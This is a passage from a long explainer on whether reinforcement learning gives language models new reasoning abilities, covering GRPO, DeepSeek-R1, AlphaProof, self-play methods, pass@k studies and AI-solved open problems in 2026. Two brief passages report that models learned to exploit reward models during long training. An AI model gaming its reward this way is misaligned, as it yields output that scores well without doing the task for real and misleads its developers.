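STaR and the method of Singh and colleagues discard failed attempts. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that Guo and colleagues used, learns from them too. For each problem, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The weight of each attempt in training, called its advantage, is

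$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$.

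Correct attempts count for more when they are rare. If one of the eight attempts is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets +0.38. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

To stop one lucky attempt from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the size of each update. It maximises the average over many problems of

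$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives attempt $i$, divided by the probability that the model gave it before the update. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a correct attempt stops affecting the update once it has become 20% more likely, and a wrong one stops once it has become 20% less likely. The last term is a drift penalty like the one in training on human feedback. Using the group's average also saves memory and computation, because an older method, PPO, commonly estimates its baseline with a second network about as large as the model itself, as Yang and colleagues explain in their survey of training beyond human supervision.

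### Reasoning without demonstrations of reasoning

Guo and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from exploring better ones. In their view, training a model to replicate human thought leaves its performance "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars".

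The researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but didn't specify how to reason. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for using the required format. They used simple rules to compare mathematical answers with a key, and test cases to check computer programs. They didn't use a reward model for these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit one during long training. Each training step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

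DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Taking a majority vote among its answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its responses also grew longer as it began to check its own steps and try alternatives. At one point in training, it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often when going back over its work. People usually leave such false starts and corrections out of their written solutions, but the model produced them without any fine-tuning on examples of them.

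R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, Guo and colleagues built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages. They first fine-tuned on thousands of "cold-start" examples with a conversational, more human style of thinking. They then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Next, they fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024), which combined the best of the model's own outputs with material on other tasks, such as writing. Finally, they ran another round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

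The scores at each stage show which skills the examples improved and which they may have weakened. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, Codeforces hosts programming contests, and IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
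| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| R1 after the cold-start examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

The finished R1 was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at programming contests. But it still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese competition and the science questions, which fits the suspicion that human-like reasoning can limit a model's performance. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but also slightly lowered performance.

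The results show that a pretrained model can learn to solve hard problems without being fine-tuned on demonstrations of how to solve them. They are weaker evidence on whether human traces impose a limit, because the two models differed in much more than their examples. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to how few cold-start examples they had, and they didn't train a comparison model on a large set of good human traces.

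### From a hundred thousand proofs to a hundred million

R1-Zero could train only on mathematics problems whose answers were already known. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal proofs in Lean, doesn't have this restriction. Lean shows what remains to be proved, AlphaProof's neural network suggests next steps, and a search program tries the most promising ones. A proof counts only if Lean verifies every step. In 2024, Google DeepMind described how each verified proof strengthened the model so that it could solve harder problems.

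In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that they pretrained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of formal proofs that people wrote. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

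AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on, and people had written very few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language. From about a million problems, it produced about 80 million formal statements, including several versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that it can try to prove or disprove. If its answers had been checked against an answer key instead, a mistranslated problem would have been paired with the wrong answer.

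For each attempt, the system chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove the statement. It favoured problems that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more search on problems where recent attempts had failed. The network learned from its successful proofs and disproofs, which made up 90% of its training data in this phase. The other 10% came from Mathlib.

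Training made search much more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search. The network had learned to suggest the kinds of steps that earlier versions found only by trying many possibilities.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeated the loop on variants of the problem. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of them, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original. This raised its score on the past Olympiad problems from 43.7% with 12 hours of ordinary search to 58.3% with about 500 days of processor time per problem.

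At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

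This result showed that a model could go far beyond imitating the proofs in Mathlib, but not that it could beat the best people. Other models had reached gold-medal standard by the time Patel interviewed Sutton in 2025. In board games, where the rules provide the check, the approach had passed the human level years earlier, and AlphaZero's strategies changed how people play chess and Go. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics also requires inventing new ones.

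### Models that write their own problems

AlphaProof generated its own proofs, but the problems originally came from people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write the problems too. The model proposes a short computer program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. If the program reverses a list and drops the first item, for instance, the input 3, 5, 8 gives 5, 3. The model can then be asked to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives the output, or work out the program from examples. In each case, Python can check the model's answer.

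The model also earns reward for proposing useful problems. If it solves a proposed problem in a fraction $\bar{r}$ of its attempts, the reward for the proposal is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one it solves in half of them gets 0.5. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problems the model can still sometimes solve, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the model improves, the rewards for old problems fall, so it has to propose harder ones.

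The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged, according to *SPADE* (2026), a later paper on self-play. The resulting model averaged 1.8 percentage points higher on coding and mathematics tests than the best earlier models that had also skipped training on reasoning traces but had practised on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. Mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for one that specialised in code, although neither had practised on mathematics problems. Earlier models that used reinforcement learning on human-chosen coding problems had gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

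Several groups extended the idea in 2026. One extension, *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), produces answers that no human dataset could contain. Suppose a patient didn't take a drug, and a doctor wants to know how large the tumour would be if the patient had taken it. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient. But if a model writes a program that simulates how the drug affects the tumour, the program can run again with the drug added and everything else unchanged.

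Astorga and colleagues had models build these simulators one variable at a time, which worked better for large systems than writing the whole program at once. Training on simulators with made-up variables improved a model's answers about unfamiliar medical material. A model could also improve by training on simulators it had written itself, though the researchers showed this for only one round.

The program's answer is correct for the simulator, which may not match the world. When a 7-billion-parameter model turned a standard scoring system for strokes into a program, 52 of 100 attempts passed the checks and matched a reference version, compared with 20 when it wrote the program in one go. Errors in such a program are more serious than AlphaProof's mistranslations if the aim is to learn about strokes, because training on a faulty simulator teaches the model false facts.

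*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies the approach to long tasks, such as operating apps. One model explores a simulated environment, then proposes a task and a check that the environment ends up in the right state. A second model learns to do the task, and the two take turns training. This could save a lot of work, since generating the data for AppWorld, a set of such tasks, took five months of human effort.

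### What people still supply

Even Absolute Zero began with a pretrained model and a programming language that people had designed. For tasks other than coding, most versions of the loop also need people to supply problems. Singh and colleagues expect that developers will need to collect a moderate number of problems for each new kind of task, although 1,000 mathematics problems were enough for a substantial gain in their experiments. Some of Absolute Zero's successors use human material again. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) mentions one that writes questions and reference answers from documents, and another that uses labelled examples both to guide its questions and to train the model that answers them.

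People also make the verifiers, and good ones exist for only some tasks. Guo and colleagues had no reliable rule for scoring writing, so they fine-tuned R1 on human-annotated data for such tasks and used reinforcement learning only briefly. In the final stage, they used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward model. Other researchers replace the outside check with a reward for agreement among the model's own answers.

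Needing people for these things doesn't by itself create a human ceiling. People invented the rules of chess, but the rules don't limit how well a program can play. Yang and colleagues likewise base their five-step ladder only on what people must keep supplying during training, though people still choose the objectives, build the tools and audit the results. A ceiling is more likely where someone has to supply each new answer or judge each new output.

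The pretrained model may be a more serious constraint, because the verifier can only select from what the model produces. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get the loop started with GPT-2, even on addition, because GPT-2 almost never reasoned its way to a right answer. Absolute Zero improved specialised coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, so the larger models gained more. R1-Zero already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation are the key to bringing it out.

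## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only bring out existing ones?

A pretrained model might solve a problem once in a hundred attempts. If reinforcement learning gets it to solve that problem every time, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution before this training. If this is all that reinforcement learning does, practice with a verifier doesn't remove the limit set by human data. That limit could still be above the best demonstrator's level, since an imitator can sometimes outdo the people it copies, but more practice wouldn't raise it.

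### Success over many attempts

Researchers usually approach the question through *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@256 can therefore find the solution, but rarely does in a single attempt.

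To estimate pass@k for a real model, researchers draw $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. They then work out how often $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 256, the estimate of pass@128 is 75%.

Training can raise a model's average pass@$k$ over a benchmark's problems at one value of $k$ while lowering it at another. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves eight of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%, but its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 80%.

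### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

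They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it along the way:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

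The choice of algorithm made little difference. Six reinforcement learning methods had a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems, close to the base model's 69.1%. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

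Some correct answers could be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the pattern stayed the same on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six, and the trained model for four of six.

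Even so, it is hard to rule out that the base model reached some correct answers by luck. One of the two base-model solutions presented as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancel out. The programming results are more convincing because a program rarely passes a set of tests by accident. In a sample of those problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

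Yue and colleagues also measured the *perplexity* of a trained model's solutions under the base model, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. It was low, meaning that the base model gave the tokens fairly high probability on average, and they concluded that the base model could have written the solutions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an average can hide one decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution's perplexity could still be low even though the base model would almost never produce the idea it depends on.

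Other researchers have found that small models often gain less from this training than their scores suggest. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right after training. Before training, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but solved all of them when it could sample 64 answers to each problem. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so these successes were not rare.

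Du and colleagues also examined what changed inside a similar model. Training had mostly strengthened internal features related to layout, such as the breaks between steps and the markers around the final answer. When they added these features to the base model's internal activity, without training it, they recovered about 80% of the improvement. Much of the early gain came from putting answers in a form the grader could read. Over another 2,000 training steps, however, the share of correct answers, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

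### Finishing, reliability and reach

Reasoning models often run out of room before they answer, because developers limit the number of tokens they may write. A trained model can score higher just by reaching its answer sooner. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates this effect from others in 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each with the reasoning model it started from:

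$$\Delta\,\text{pass@1} = \text{finishing} + \text{reliability} + \text{reach}$$

*Finishing* is the gain from answering within the budget, and *reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished. *Reach* is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. To allow for chance, Yang subtracts the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong eight times.

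Leaving reach aside, suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Finishing more attempts accounts for 18 points of the gain ($(0.9 - 0.6) \times 0.6 = 0.18$), and greater reliability accounts for the other 6 ($0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.06$).

For four of the 20 models, the starting model often hit the token limit used in training before finishing. On physics problems, these four gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and only 0.2 from reliability. The other 16, whose starting models nearly always finished, gained 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these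 wins held up on further sampling or reading.

A model that runs out of tokens may still be able to solve the problem. Yang tested this by giving the starting models up to 64,000 tokens. On the problems where training had helped most at a limit of 4,000 tokens, their score rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68% at the short limit. So the starting models could solve most of these problems but often needed more than 4,000 tokens.

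Failing eight attempts is weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model's ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, and if training then raises its success rate to 50%, the problem counts as newly within reach. Yang found few such problems even with this generous measure, which is strong evidence that the training gave these models few new abilities. However, the models had all learned to write long reasoning traces beforehand, many of them by imitating stronger models, so they may have had less left to discover than a freshly pretrained model would.

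### When every attempt fails

Under GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because their advantages are all zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens most on the hardest problems, where the model would have to learn something new.

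The chance that a group of $G$ attempts includes a success is pass@G. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives it something to learn from in 7.7% of groups. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to about one group in 1,250. Meanwhile, the model keeps changing in response to easier problems, and nothing in those updates keeps it from losing its rare successes on hard ones. This may be why pass@256 falls.

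Yue and colleagues contrast this with board games, in which programs have improved by reinforcement learning with no evident limit. A Go program chooses among a few hundred moves, and one side wins every game, so even random play produces wins to learn from. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and almost every random sequence is nonsense. The model needs pretraining to get any reward, but pretraining also keeps its attempts close to the text it was trained on.

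Still, a model may become able to solve a problem after practising on others. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It will find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will find the ten-step proof 35% of the time. The training has only made the model more likely to take steps it could already take, yet it can now find a proof that it wouldn't have found before in any practical number of attempts.

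### Combining known skills

Several groups have tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by using artificial tasks, so that they know exactly what the model could do beforehand. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10 like hours on a clock. In some problems the model had to carry out a series of operations, which suits a method that works through them in order. In others it saw the result and had to find the starting number, which suits a method that undoes the operations from the end.

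Researchers fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems of two to five steps, using solutions that worked forwards, backwards or a mixture of both. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The model trained only on the forward method barely improved on these, from 57.0% to 58.3%. The model trained on both methods went from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it quickly learned which method to use for which problem. None of the models produced a method it hadn't seen.

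Training did improve methods that the models already had. The model that knew only the backward method went from 38.9% to 96.0% on longer problems suited to that method. It improved only when the practice problems were harder than the examples; more practice at two to five steps didn't help. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they chained several problems together, so that each used the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five if the examples had included chains of two. Without any examples of chains, the model made no progress, although it could solve each part.

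They note that this conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Yuan and colleagues first taught a model to apply individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, to strings of characters, while withholding combinations like $f(g(x))$. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to combine functions, and the skill carried over to new settings. They conclude that models can acquire genuinely new skills this way.

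Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, also found that models can learn to combine skills, using questions about invented people. A model might have memorised that Ben Carter is Amina Khan's business partner, and read in its prompt that Khan is the chief editor of the magazine Global View. To name the occupation of the editor's business partner, it has to combine what it memorised with what it read. One group of models first learned separately to recall facts and to read them from a prompt. Another learned from worked examples of the combined task.

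The models that had imitated the combined task correctly answered 90% of questions that followed a familiar pattern, but only 18% of questions involving a kind of relationship they had never been asked about. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to the second score, and by $k = 32$ the models had the same pass@k without it as with it. The models with the two separate skills started lower but improved greatly with reinforcement learning. Even at $k = 512$, they stayed well ahead of the same models without it. Most of the gain disappeared if they lacked either skill.

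*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills often improved those skills but didn't reliably help with tasks that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much the same for mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained on reinforcement learning data that left out a third of the basic skills did not recover those skills until the data again included examples that used them in combination.

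### Longer training, partial credit and a few examples

If reinforcement learning stalls because successes are too rare, anything that makes them more common should help. The simplest option is to train for longer. Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Longer training alone doesn't explain this, because the model Yue and colleagues trained got worse at pass@256 as training went on. But by the last step, that model had trained on the same 2,000 problems roughly 29 times, and varied problems might have had a different effect.

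Yang's 20 models include ProRL v2, a successor to ProRL. Its gain on physics at its training limit came entirely from finishing answers within the budget. This is evidence against the idea that long training gave the model new knowledge of physics, but it doesn't refute the original ProRL claim, which concerned other problems and many more attempts.

Developers can also give partial credit, known as a *dense* reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a particular film quotation. A 1.7-billion-parameter model at first produced it in about 0.5% of attempts. This rose to 10% with a reward only for the full quotation, and to nearly 50% with a reward for getting closer to it, letter by letter.

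The next experiment used a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. Rewarding good intermediate steps, such as first factoring the left side into $(3x + 2y)(4x - 3y)$, gives the model something to learn from before it can solve the whole problem. A 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts at first, 10.2% after training on the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training with credit for five intermediate steps.

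Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach a model behaviour that its base model almost never shows. But a behaviour that occurs 0.5% of the time has a pass@1024 above 99%, and one that occurs 3.9% of the time has a pass@128 above 99%. By Yue and colleagues' standard, both were already within the base model's abilities. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, so that its success rate was zero, the dense reward got it to complete more of the steps but never to solve the problem. The partial credit also depended on knowing the solution in advance, and they trained and tested on the same problem, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can discover anything new.

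Cai and colleagues used a small number of examples instead. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve. After that, they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran the whole cycle three times.

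Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models could now solve problems they had previously failed in all 256 attempts, so their abilities did expand, but their first successes on those problems came from imitation. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces beat its base model at every value of $k$ they tested. Imitation can therefore give a model abilities that it doesn't gain from its own practice, as long as a person or another model already has them. In Yue and colleagues' test, the source was R1, a much larger model that had itself learned by reinforcement learning.

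Hints have helped less in Yang's tests. Two of the released models had trained with hints, and these models gained at most 1.8 points of reach. Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and tried five ways of giving it the physical setup of each problem. None of the five clearly improved on ordinary reinforcement learning when the model was tested on new problems without that help.

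### What the base model has to bring

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. Qu proposes measuring two things before training. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. *Primitive coverage* is how well it performs each component skill when told which step to take. Qu scores coverage by the weakest skill, so a model that carries out three necessary steps with 99%, 95% and 40% accuracy has a coverage of 40%.

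If a model has the necessary skills and often combines them correctly, reinforcement learning should make existing solutions more common, as Yue and colleagues found. If it has the skills but almost never combines them, training may produce a new combination, as long as the model occasionally succeeds during training. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs more examples first. Researchers can test whether the difficulty is in combining the steps by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution and measuring how much more often it completes the rest.

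Qu tested the idea on strings of five digits with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Three small models learned one or both operations, and some also trained on 100 or 300 examples of the two combined. All three then received the same reinforcement learning on combinations. The table shows their pass@1 on new combinations before and after this training.

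| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

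All three models that had learned both operations could perform each one almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Afterwards, only Gemma had improved. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for learning to start. A similar difference in rare early successes could explain why Yuan and colleagues saw models learn to combine skills and Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't, though nobody has shown this directly.

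Of Qu's two measures, full-solution support fits the results better than primitive coverage. The most important factor in these tests was whether the model ever happened to produce a complete solution during training. Models that had learned one operation and seen 300 combined examples still failed almost completely when asked to perform the other operation alone, but reinforcement learning improved them substantially. Qu acknowledges that primitive coverage hasn't yet been shown to predict anything that full-solution support doesn't.

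### What would settle the question

Most of this evidence comes from small open models and modest amounts of training. Qu applied 150 updates to models of under 2 billion parameters, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for at most 1,000 steps. Yue and colleagues' own run involved about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, a far larger model. None of these studies tested systems as capable as those that solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Larger models have more skills to combine and succeed more often by chance, so reinforcement learning could achieve more with them than it did in these studies.

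A decisive experiment would need a large model with fully documented training data, and a task that no model can pass by guessing, such as proving theorems in Lean. Researchers would set aside 100 theorems and give the base model a million attempts at each. If it never proves a particular theorem, its chance of proving that theorem on any one attempt is very likely below three in a million. These 100 million attempts would be expensive, at about 19 times the number used in R1-Zero's entire training.

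They would then train one copy of the model by reinforcement learning on other theorems, for as long as leading developers do, rewarding only complete proofs and giving no worked examples. They would fine-tune another copy once on correct proofs the base model had already found, to test how much it helps to make existing successes more common. If the first copy could then prove many of the original theorems within a few attempts and the second still couldn't, reinforcement learning would, for practical purposes, have added an ability. If both did equally well, it would only have brought out existing abilities. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes, and with some component skills left out of pretraining, would show whether the answer changes with scale and whether Qu's measures predict it.

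## What the open problems solved by AI in 2026 show

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and Lean checked many of the proofs. A model that could find only what some person already knew could not have solved them. The four results below differ in how much people contributed.

### Four results

The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which are rules that move every vector in a space. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. When ordinary space is rotated about an axis, for example, the axis is an invariant subspace because every point on it stays on it. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every linear operator has an invariant subspace besides zero and the whole space. The question was whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional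 Hilbert space, for operators that stretch vectors by at most a fixed factor and for subspaces that contain their own limit points. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in some Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles.

On December 2, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes how it combines increasingly large finite-dimensional spaces, using operators that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. Small perturbations then make it possible to pass to a limit. The finite pieces have invariant subspaces, but the limiting operator has only the two trivial ones. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic credits the paper and the Lean proof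 to an internal Claude model, and its researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof, ran it through three independent checkers and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces.

The second result is an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. Suppose an electricity company wants to connect 1,000 towns and knows the cost of every possible line. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of lines that connects them all. For decades, computer scientists had wanted an algorithm that finds it in time proportional to the size of the input, $n$, without making random choices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known algorithm took time proportional to $n\,\alpha(n)$. The function $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it doesn't exceed 4 for any network that could physically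 exist, so the gap mattered only in theory. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap in November. They wrote that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had checked, simplified and clarified the work.

Google's result concerns the time it takes to split a whole number $N$ into primes. Mathematicians express such times as

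$$L_N[a, c] = \exp\big((c + o(1))\,(\ln N)^{a}\,(\ln \ln N)^{1-a}\big)$$

where the $o(1)$ term shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. The best proven guarantee, from 1992, was $L_N[1/2, 1]$. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a system of agents based on Gemini 4, improved this to $L_N[1/3, 105]$. The smaller exponent wins eventually, but because of the factor of 105, the new guarantee is better only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits, if one ignores the $o(1)$ terms. Mathematicians already believed that an existing method achieves the exponent 1/3, but nobody had proved such a guarantee without relying on unproven assumptions. Google's researchers built the system and wrote the opening prompt, and Cogentic produced the proof and its Lean version without further help.

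People contributed the most to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the primes are distributed. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below $x$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$. When $x$ is a million, $\sqrt{x}$ is 1,000, and the estimate is about 130 higher than the actual count of 78,498.

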